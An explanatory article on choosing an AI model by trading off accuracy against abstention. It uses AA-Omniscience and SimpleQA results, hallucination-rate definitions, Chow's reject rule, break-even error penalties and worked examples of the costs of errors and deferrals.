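# Choosing which AI model to deploy when the most accurate one is not the one that best knows when to abstain

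## What does it mean for one model to lead on accuracy and another on abstention?

When a user asks a large language model for a fact, the model can give the right answer, give a wrong one, or abstain by giving no answer, for example by replying that it does not know. Organisations usually start choosing a model by looking at published test results. In those results, one model often gets the most questions right, while another gets fewer right but more often abstains where it would otherwise have been wrong.

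The accuracy and abstention rankings differ because they measure different abilities. Answering correctly requires knowledge. To abstain well, a model needs an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, and training that makes it decline to answer when that signal is weak. A developer can improve either ability without changing the other.

### Correct, wrong and unanswered

Let c, w and a be the fractions of all questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and leaves unanswered. They add up to 1, and every measure below is calculated from them.

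Accuracy alone is not enough to compare two models, because models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models, the older o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have one right answer. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and left 1% unanswered. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left 52% unanswered. The table gives these results for 100 questions and adds, for contrast, an imaginary model that never answers.

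| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong (w) | 75 | 26 | 0 |
| Unanswered (a) | 1 | 52 | 100 |
| Accuracy: c | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Coverage: c + w | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| Selective error: w / (c + w) | 76% | 54% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate: w / (w + a) | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Net score: c − w, in points | −51 | −4 | 0 |

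Accuracy is the share of all questions, including unanswered ones, that the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, whether correctly or not. Selective error is the share of its answers that are wrong, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The net score is the correct share of all questions minus the wrong share, times 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

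On accuracy, o4-mini leads GPT-5-thinking-mini by two points. But GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 51 fewer questions per hundred, which meant only 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, which was wrong three times out of four.

Hallucination rates can have different denominators. OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives o4-mini a rate of 75%. The table uses the definition from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark described below, which gives it 99%. GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate is 26% by OpenAI's definition and 33% by AA-Omniscience's. A buyer comparing vendors' hallucination rates should first check which denominator each vendor used.

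The right-hand column is a warning. A model that never answers gets a perfect hallucination rate and, on this test, the best net score of the three, because both real models were wrong more often than right.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most public rankings use accuracy, which scores both a wrong answer and an abstention as zero. OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but if it says it doesn't know, it is certain to score zero. More generally, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is never the worse strategy, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average and beats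 abstaining only when p is above one half.

That follows from arithmetic. OpenAI also claims that developers build models that guess because accuracy dominates the leaderboards, and that adding a few tests that penalise errors will not help while hundreds of others reward guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, makes the same argument in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of its new benchmark, but adds a sensible restriction. When the task is to write code, an attempt that may fail is often worth having because somebody can run the code and check it, but a model should never make up a fact.

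The claim about developers is plausible, but the o4-mini comparison cannot establish it, because the two models differ in far more than how they were scored. OpenAI traces the origin of false answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast amount of text. A large enough model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows none, so a model that has not memorised it can only produce a plausible date. On this account, accuracy scoring explains why later training fails to remove these false answers.

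### Three kinds of non-answer

A question can go unanswered for three different reasons, and a user who sees only that there is no answer may not be able to tell which one applies.

The model may abstain by responding "I don't know" or "I would need to check a source." Abstention benchmarks are designed to measure this behaviour.

Alternatively, the model may answer and the caller, meaning the software or organisation that sent the question, may withhold the answer because the model's confidence in it is too low. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that choose among listed options and return a probability for each. For one of these models, 81.5% of all choices are correct. If the caller accepts only choices with a probability of at least 0.8, it keeps 68% of them, and 95% of those are correct. By applying this threshold, without changing the model,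 the caller loses about 17 correct answers per hundred questions and removes about 15 wrong ones. On knowledge questions, the model can also abstain itself, because its developers include "I don't know" among the options and train it to choose that option when its confidence is low.

Finally, a safety rule may block the answer. Such a policy refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, since a model may know how a toxin works and still decline to explain it. A blocked request may also be answered by a different model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with a setting that sends safety-flagged requests to one of two other Claude models, and those substitutes produced about 4% of the output across the evaluator's main set of tests. A score published under one model's name can therefore include another model's answers, and policy refusals can shift a benchmark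 result for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

Distinguishing the three matters because each has a different remedy. Poor abstention calls for a different model, prompt or training. The caller can move a badly placed threshold, and can raise a policy refusal with the vendor.

### How AA-Omniscience measures both abilities

AA-Omniscience is the benchmark that most directly tests both knowledge and abstention. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. For example, a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law had more than one right answer, so the agent narrowed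 it to Privy Council cases from 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and kept the set hard, so scores reflect how a model behaves near the limits of its knowledge, not on everyday requests.

The model has no search engine or documents. Before each question, it is instructed to answer only if it is confident and advised that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as not attempted.

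That makes four grades, one more than the scheme above. The extra grade makes little difference in practice, because all three published measures count a partially correct answer the same way as an abstention. It adds nothing to the accuracy or the net score, and it counts only in the denominator of the hallucination rate. Below, the unanswered share includes partial answers.

Jackson and colleagues themselves point out a weakness of the net score. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

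In October 2026 the company replaced the question set. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped 600 it had already published, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones and added new ones. As a result, most models score lower on the new set, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Comparing scores within the first version also requires some caution, because the company changed the grading model more than once, most recently in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its August update, which covered several tests, raised scores slightly and left model rankings largely unchanged.

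### The leaders from launch to December 2026

Different models led on accuracy and abstention from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the highest accuracy, 39%. Of the questions GPT-5 did not get right, it answered 81% wrongly despite the instruction to hold back. This rate, called the hallucination rate, was lowest for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 26%, but that model's accuracy was only 16%. Claude 4.1 Opus led on neither measure but had the best net score, with 36% accuracy and a fairly low hallucination rate.

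The leading models have changed several times since, but accuracy and hallucination rate have continued to have different leaders. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had a Google model first for accuracy and Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest for hallucination, excluding two older Claude Opus models listed at 0%. Those zeros look like missing data, because the leaderboard gave neither model an accuracy figure and one of them had a rate of 48% at launch. In April, Artificial Analysis listed models from three different companies as the leaders on the three measures. By August, it had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leading on both accuracy and net score, while MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate. The December leaders come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses the new questions.

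| Date and version | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, v1 | Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high), 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| March 2026, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| April 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| August 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5, 43 |
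| December 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

No model led on both accuracy and hallucination rate on any of these dates. The accuracy leader had the best net score in August and December, and a third model had it on the other three dates, so the net score does not consistently favour either knowledge or caution.

Each leaderboard entry is a model at a particular setting, so one model can appear several times. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the three highest accuracies, scoring 79% with the maximum amount of reasoning before answering, then 78% and 77% with progressively less.

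### More answers and the same net score

A model can become more accurate without improving its net score if its hallucination rate also rises. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67.2% accuracy, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. This was the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured at the time. But the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, so the two models' net scores were level.

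The share of wrong answers is w = h(1 − c), where h is the hallucination rate and c is the share of correct answers. For Fable 5, this is 0.636 × 34.6, or about 22.0 wrong answers per hundred questions, and for Fable 5.1 it is 0.726 × 32.8, or about 23.8. Subtracting the wrong share from the correct share gives 43.4 for both models.

| Per 100 questions | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4 | 67.2 |
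| Wrong | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Unanswered or partial | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 thus gave 3.6 more answers per hundred questions, with 1.8 more correct and 1.8 more wrong. This could have happened if the newer model guessed on a few questions that its predecessor declined to answer, with even odds of being right, or if it learned some new facts and became a little less careful elsewhere. Telling these explanations apart would require the models' answers to individual questions.

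Whether the change is an improvement depends on the user. The net score counts a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a correct one is good. Users for whom a wrong answer is worse than that were better off with Fable 5, and those for whom it is less bad were better off with Fable 5.1.

### When a low hallucination rate misleads

MiniCPM5-1B, the model with the 1% hallucination rate in August, has about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, the accuracy leader at launch, has three trillion. In March, models with roughly one billion parameters on the same leaderboard answered between 4% and 7% of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B was about as accurate, it left more than nine questions in ten unanswered, and it made almost no errors because it answered so few.

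Such a small model can do well at abstaining because the limits of narrow knowledge are easier to recognise than those of broad but patchy knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that has no Māori can simply reply that it does not know, whereas a model that has some must assess how reliable its answer is.

The measure can also mislead about models that people might actually deploy. On the March leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Haiku, run without extended reasoning, had a hallucination rate of 25% and an accuracy of 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which implies a hallucination rate of about 50%, twice Haiku's. But both models gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini gave 55 correct answers and Haiku gave 14, so about six in ten of Haiku's answers were wrong, against fewer than three in ten of Gemini's.

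The two rankings can differ because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not get right, and a model that knows more has fewer of those. A knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate but make fewer errors in total than a less knowledgeable model with a low rate. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but it can guide a choice only alongside accuracy or, better still, all three shares.

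The December leaders present a more realistic choice than the August ones because Gemini 4 is Google's current family of models. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and left about 9 unanswered. For Gemini 4 Carbon, we can work out limits from the published leaders. Its hallucination rate of 4% means it gave at most 4 wrong answers per hundred questions. Fable 5.2 at various settings held the three highest net scores, the lowest of them 64, so Carbon's accuracy was at most about 65%, and it left at least a third of the questions unanswered. Choosing Carbon over Fable 5.2 would therefore avoid at least 8 wrong answers per hundred questions but lose at least 13 correct ones. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

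## At what cost of error does the cautious model become the better choice?

The cautious model becomes the better choice once a wrong answer costs more than a certain multiple of the cost of leaving a question unanswered. A buyer can calculate that multiple from the two models' shares of correct and wrong answers. The multiple is about four for Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, two of the leading models of December 2026.

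A buyer who agrees that errors are worse than abstentions could still reasonably pick either model, because the choice depends on how much worse they are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers.

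### Chow's rule for a single question

The arithmetic is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was studying machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints his 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel, in which a rejected character goes to another scan or to a person.

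Let E be the cost of a wrong answer and D the cost of a deferral, and let a correct answer cost nothing. Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. If the model answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p)E on average. Deferring costs D. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as deferring when (1 − p)E ≤ D, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − D/E.

Suppose a firm pays a clerk €10 to handle each question the model declines to answer, and loses €40 on each wrong answer. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 10/40, or 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right costs €8 on average, which is less than the clerk's €10. At 70%, the average cost is €12, so the question should go to the clerk.

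If a wrong answer costs no more than a deferral, the threshold is zero or lower and the model should always answer. As errors become more expensive the threshold approaches 100%. (Readers who go back to the 1970 paper should know that Chow's t is the ratio D/E, so the 75% threshold in this example appears there as 0.25.)

Applying the rule doesn't require an exact probability, only an estimate on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a deferral that costs a fifth as much as an error. The threshold is then 0.8, so the model should answer whether its probability of being correct is 0.88 or 0.96. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities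 are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

The threshold is the minimum for each answer, and most answers given are well above it, so their average accuracy is higher than the threshold. For GLiDE, according to Allahyar and colleagues, a threshold of 0.9 keeps 56.0% of its choices, of which 97.4% are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.8, the setting described earlier, adds about 12 answers per hundred questions, roughly 10 right and 2 wrong, so only about 84% of the added answers are right. A user whose cost of error calls for a 90% threshold should reject them, even though the average accuracy with them included is still 95%.

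### From costs to an error penalty

Benchmarks work in points instead of money, but the conversion is simple. Take a deferral as the zero point. A correct answer saves the cost of a deferral, D, and we can call that saving 1 point. A wrong answer costs E where a deferral would have cost D, so it is worse by E − D. In points, the error penalty is

L = (E − D)/D.

In the firm's case, L is (40 − 10)/10, or 3. The confidence threshold in terms of L is t = L/(1 + L). This is the same threshold as before, because 1 + L equals E/D, so L/(1 + L) equals (E − D)/E, or 1 − D/E.

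| Cost of a wrong answer, in deferrals (E/D) | Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues ran their experiments at these four penalties. A penalty of 3 means that a wrong answer is as bad as four deferrals, not three, because the penalty measures only how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral.

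The first two rows correspond to familiar measures, though few buyers would deliberately choose the assumptions behind them. Choosing by accuracy assumes that a wrong answer costs the same as a deferral, and choosing by net score assumes that it costs twice as much.

Some tests give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues show that, for any penalty, some amount of partial credit creates the same incentives. If a correct answer earns 1 point, deducting 3 points for an error is equivalent to giving 0 for an error and 0.75 for an abstention.

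For a given penalty, a model's score is c − Lw. Its average cost per question is wE + aD, which becomes D × (1 − (c − Lw)) after substituting a = 1 − c − w. Deferring every question would cost D per question, so the score is the fraction of that cost the model saves. A model that scores 43 points per hundred questions saves 43%, and a model with a negative score costs more than deferring every question.

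### The break-even penalty between two models

Call the accurate model A and the cautious model B, and suppose that A gives more correct answers and also more wrong ones. A has the higher score when cA − LwA is greater than cB − LwB, or equivalently when

cA − cB > L(wA − wB).

The two models are equally good at the break-even penalty,

L* = (cA − cB)/(wA − wB).

If the buyer's own penalty is below L*, A is better. If it is above L*, B is better.

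Switching from B to A adds both correct and wrong answers, and L* is the number of extra correct answers for each extra wrong one. The matching threshold, L*/(1 + L*), is the share of the extra answers that are right. A is worth choosing if that share exceeds the buyer's threshold, which is Chow's rule applied to a batch of answers instead of a single one. How often A is right overall doesn't matter for this comparison, just as GLiDE's 95% average didn't matter for the answers added by lowering its threshold.

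"Extra" here means net. B may well know some things that A gets wrong, but if the costs are the same for every question, these differences cancel out and only the totals matter. This makes the rule easy to use, because the buyer doesn't need the models' confidence values or their answers to individual questions.

Kalai and colleagues reran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA and again found the older model slightly more accurate. o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. Per hundred questions, o4-mini therefore gave 4.6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones, which puts L* at 0.08. o4-mini would be the better choice only for someone to whom a wrong answer was barely worse than no answer.

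### Claude Fable against Gemini 4 Argon

The choice between the leading models is much closer. On AA-Omniscience in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68.4% of the questions correctly and about 22.1% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 48.3% correctly and about 2.2% wrongly. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave 20.1 more correct answers and 19.9 more wrong ones. About half of its extra answers were right, so L* was almost exactly 1.

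The two models have nearly equal net scores, 46.3 and 46.1, but they are interchangeable only if the buyer considers a wrong answer twice as bad as a deferral. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Argon scores 41.7 and Fable 5.1 scores 2.1.

In Artificial Analysis's December results, Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Per hundred questions, that is 30.7 more correct answers than Argon and 9.8 more wrong ones, which raises L* to about 3.1 and the matching threshold to about 76%. Argon is now the better choice only if a wrong answer is more than about 4.1 times as bad as a deferral, whereas against Fable 5.1 twice as bad was enough.

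| Points per 100 questions | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 46.3 | 2.1 | −130.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm that pays €10 for a deferral and €40 for an error is in the L = 3 column. If its questions were like the benchmark's, a hundred of them would cost €1,000 with no model, €979 with Fable 5.1, €583 with Argon and €570 with Fable 5.2. Most of the Fable 5.2 total comes from errors (€480, plus €90 for deferrals), while most of the Argon total comes from deferrals (€495, plus €88 for errors). If an error cost €100 instead of €40, the total would therefore rise to €1,290 with Fable 5.2, more than with no model, but only to €715 with Argon.

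The €13 gap at L = 3 is too small to rely on, because the leaderboard page rounds Fable 5.2's results to whole numbers. Its accuracy of 79% could be anything from 78.5% to 79.5%, and its net score of 67 anything from 66.5 to 67.5. The wrong share is accuracy minus net score, so it could be anywhere from 11% to 13%. Rounding in the wrong share affects L* more than rounding in the correct share, because the formula for L* divides by the small difference between the models' wrong shares.

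| Fable 5.2's unrounded figures | Wrong per 100 | L* against Argon | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 78.5, net score 67.5 | 11 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Accuracy 79.0, net score 67.0 | 12 | 3.1 | 76% |
| Accuracy 79.5, net score 66.5 | 13 | 2.9 | 74% |

A buyer with a penalty of 2 can choose Fable 5.2, and a buyer with a penalty of 5 can choose Argon, because rounding doesn't change the result in either case. At a penalty of 3, the published figures are too rounded to show which model is better. That buyer should ask for unrounded shares, or accept that the two models are about equally good on this measure and decide on other grounds.

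### When one model is better on both counts

Sometimes there is no trade-off. Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers than Fable 5.1 and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher at every penalty and a buyer can drop Fable 5.1 from the comparison. For this pair, the formula gives 10.6/(−10.1), or about −1. A negative result means only that one model is better on both counts, not that the choice changes at that penalty.

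If two models give the same number of wrong answers, the formula divides by zero, and the model with more correct answers is better at every penalty. The earlier comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Haiku was close to this case, and Gemini was clearly better. The buyer doesn't need to estimate E and D in such cases, so it makes sense to compare the shares first.

Whether one model gives both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones can also depend on the instructions. When Kalai and colleagues told the two smaller models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It answered 21.8% of questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, against 20.2% and 79.3% for o4-mini. This made GPT-5-mini slightly better on both measures, although it had been less accurate than o4-mini without that instruction. A break-even penalty therefore applies only to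 the settings at which two models were compared, and it can change or disappear if either model uses a different threshold for abstaining.

### The option of never answering

A buyer can also use no model and defer everything. This option scores zero at every penalty, so a model that scores below zero is worse than using no model, even before counting its price.

The break-even formula also covers the case where B never answers. Then cB and wB are both zero, so L* is c/w and the matching threshold is c/(c + w), the share of the model's answers that are right. A model is therefore worth using only if that share is higher than the buyer's threshold.

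| | Share of answers that are right | Worse than never answering above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76% | L = 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | L = 6.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | L = 22 |

This baseline can be hard to beat, even for models that are told the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues included the rule in each prompt when they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. These models are older than the ones in the table and faced different questions, so the results don't carry over directly, but Fable 5.2 also falls below zero at a penalty of 9.

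A model with a negative score may still be useful to the buyer. It may be able to answer many questions correctly but attempt too many at its current threshold, in which case making it abstain more often could raise the score above zero.

### When a third model wins in between

With three or more options, each can be best over its own range of penalties. If the options are Fable 5.2, Argon and never answering, Fable 5.2 is best up to a penalty of about 3.1, Argon from there to about 22, and never answering beyond that.

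The same thing can happen with two versions of one system. Kalai and colleagues added a check to each of their four models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Without the check and without a stated scoring rule, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of questions correctly and 28% wrongly. With the check, it answered 61% correctly and 9% wrongly. The check lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points but avoided 19 wrong answers per hundred questions. If a correct answer earns one point, the checked version scores higher than the unchecked one at any penalty above about 0.5 points per wrong answer, and higher than never answering at penalties up to nearly 7.

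A middle model is the best choice for some range of penalties if it outscores both outer models at their break-even penalty. Otherwise, one of the outer models matches or beats it at every penalty, even if neither outer model is better on both counts.

Gemini 4 Carbon, run at its high reasoning setting, is a natural candidate for penalties between those that favor Fable 5.2 and those that favor Argon. It would have to score more than about 41 at a penalty of 3.1, where the other two tie. If it gave 5 wrong answers per hundred, it would need more than 57 correct ones. It could have at most about 69 because, as before, its net score can be at most 64. With 62 correct answers, for example, Carbon would be the best of the three at penalties from about 2.4 to 4.9. It would then beat both Fable 5.2 and Argon at our firm's penalty of 3, where those two nearly tie.

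### Unequal costs and costs that don't add up

The break-even rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad and all deferrals are equally bad. Chow did not think this was always realistic. In 1957, Chow noted that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine, presumably because nobody would mistake an asterisk for an amount of money. Chow's general method gives each kind of misreading its own weight, and the single threshold is the special case in which all errors have the same weight. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that overstating a lift's capacity on a sign is worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

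An average penalty works as long as a model's errors are spread evenly over minor and serious questions. Suppose one question in ten is serious, with a penalty of 21 for an error, and the rest have a penalty of 1, so that the average is 3. If Fable 5.2's 12 errors are spread evenly, it scores 43, as before. If 3 of the 12 fall on serious questions, it loses 63 points for those and 9 for the others, and its score drops to 7. If none of them do, it scores 67. Argon scores 41.7 with its errors spread evenly, so either model can be the better choice without any change in the published shares.

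Chow's rule can easily accommodate this. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a deferral cost that varies by case, so each case has its own threshold. In this example, the threshold would be 50% for ordinary questions and about 95% for serious ones. To choose a model in the same way, one can group the test questions by seriousness and calculate c, w and L* for each group.

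Costs can also depend on the direction of the error. For yes-or-no decisions, Allahyar and colleagues say a model should predict yes when the probability of yes is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the model should predict yes whenever that probability is at least 10%. The share of wrong answers doesn't reflect this difference in cost because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally.

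The rule also assumes that costs add up, so that a hundred errors cost a hundred times as much as one. This is reasonable for small, unrelated mistakes, but it fails when one error can bankrupt the firm, or when a model gives the same wrong answer to thousands of customers and they sue together. It can fail for deferrals too, because a deferral adds little cost while the clerk has spare time, but once the queue is full, each further deferral delays all the others.

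When a hard limit matters more than the average cost, the buyer should apply the limit first. Chow offered a second criterion for this case, which is to fix the share of cases that the machine may reject and then minimise the errors among the rest. An office whose staff can handle at most 20 deferred questions per hundred can't use Argon at its benchmark operating point, whatever an error costs, because Argon leaves about 50 unanswered. An office that can tolerate at most 5 wrong answers per hundred can't use Fable 5.2, which gives about 12. An office with both limits can use neither model at these operating points.

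## How can the costs of errors and of deferrals be estimated?

A buyer can estimate both costs by listing what may happen after a wrong answer and after no answer, then giving each outcome a probability and a cost. Rough estimates are enough for choosing between Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and no model, because the buyer only needs to know whether the error penalty is below about 3, above about 22 or in between. The estimates can be in any unit, such as minutes or euros, because the confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

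### What happens after a wrong answer

Much depends on whether somebody notices the error in time. Let n be the chance that somebody does, R the cost of an error caught in time, and U the cost of one that slips through. The average cost of an error is then

E = nR + (1 − n)U.

R is mostly the cost of the time it takes to find and fix the mistake. U is the chance that an uncaught error does harm, multiplied by the cost of that harm, plus liability. Lost trust belongs in both, since people may discover an error at once or only after it has hurt someone. If one in fifty customers who notice a mistake leaves, and each customer is worth €100, lost trust adds €2 to R.

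Liability is easy to count twice, because compensation moves part of the victim's loss to the deployer without creating a new loss. A deployer that has already counted the whole harm should therefore add only the cost of lawyers and investigations. One that counts only its own expenses should include the compensation and leave out the victim's loss.

### What happens after no answer

A deferral takes up the time of whoever handles the question, and the delay may do damage. Some users give up and lose the benefit of the answer, and some stop using the service.

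Others turn to a worse source, which has a surprising effect on the threshold. Suppose a share s of the users who get no answer ask elsewhere, that the other source is wrong with probability q, and that its errors cost as much as the model's. If d is the rest of the cost of deferring, then D = d + sqE, and Chow's rule gives

t = 1 − d/E − sq.

The threshold can't rise above 1 − sq, however serious an error is. If everyone who gets no answer turns to a source that is right 85% of the time, the model should answer whenever it has at least an 85% chance of being right.

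### A study aid and a drug-dose query

The figures in these two examples are invented, but they show how the parts combine.

A student revising for a history exam asks an AI study aid for the date of a treaty. The student notices half of all wrong answers, because they clash with the course notes, and loses 7 minutes each time, 2 doubting the answer and 5 looking up the right one. With an unnoticed error, the student loses the equivalent of 15 minutes, 10 for the fact not learned and 5 for unlearning the false one. E is therefore 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 15, or 11 minutes. When the study aid abstains, four students in five spend 5 minutes looking up the date and the fifth gives up, losing 10 minutes' worth of learning. That makes D 6 minutes, L about 0.8 and the threshold 45%. The study aid should answer even when it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and Fable 5.2 is clearly the better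 model for it.

Suppose a nurse asks for the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient with poor kidney function. If the model abstains, the nurse calls the hospital pharmacist. The call costs €15 in staff time and the delay causes €5 of harm on average, so D, the cost of a deferral, is €20. A wrong dose that somebody catches costs €30 to put right. A wrong dose that reaches the patient has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a serious injury. The hospital values such an injury at €100,000 and would spend another €10,000 on lawyers and an investigation, so U, the average cost of an uncaught error, is €110,000 / 20, or €5,500. The average cost of all errors then depends on how many wrong doses the staff catch.

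| Wrong doses caught in time | E | Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Best option at benchmark shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €577 | 28 | 97% | No model |
| 95% | €304 | 14 | 93% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 99% | €85 | 3.2 | 76% | Argon and Fable 5.2 about equal |

The hospital should focus on measuring the catch rate, for example by planting wrong doses in a trial and counting how many get through. Doubling the value it puts on an injury would matter less than learning that the staff catch 90% of errors rather than 99%.

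Catching errors may also cost money. If the staff reach 99% only by checking every answer against a reference book, at €5 a time, then correct answers cost €5 as well. A correct answer then saves only €15 compared with deferring, so the threshold rises to 1 − 15/85, or about 82%, and Argon becomes the better choice.

The cost of deferring also depends on whether people turn to a worse source when the model gives no answer. Suppose the staff catch 90% of wrong doses, but at night one in five nurses who get no answer relies on memory instead of calling the pharmacist, and memory is wrong a quarter of the time. Deferring then costs 0.8 × €20 + 0.2 × 0.25 × €577, or about €45, and the penalty drops from 28 to about 12. The hospital should now use Argon, although it should have used no model if a pharmacist were always on call.

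### Putting dollar prices on errors, delay and abstention

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives a general method for comparing models by cost. It prices each error, each second of delay and each abstention at the most that the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid it. The cost of a question is the fee for running the model plus whichever of these prices apply, and the best model is the one with the lowest average cost.

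The method was tested on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using only questions with numerical answers. Three of the six models tested, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The others were GPT-4.1 and two of Meta's Llama models. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

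If delay costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.20, according to the paper's results, though its abstract gives $0.01. Redoing a five-minute task costs more than $0.20 at any wage above about $2 an hour, the paper notes. Putting a price on delay raises the threshold much further. If delay costs up to $5 a minute, the reasoning models are generally better only when an error costs more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold in the results is $100.

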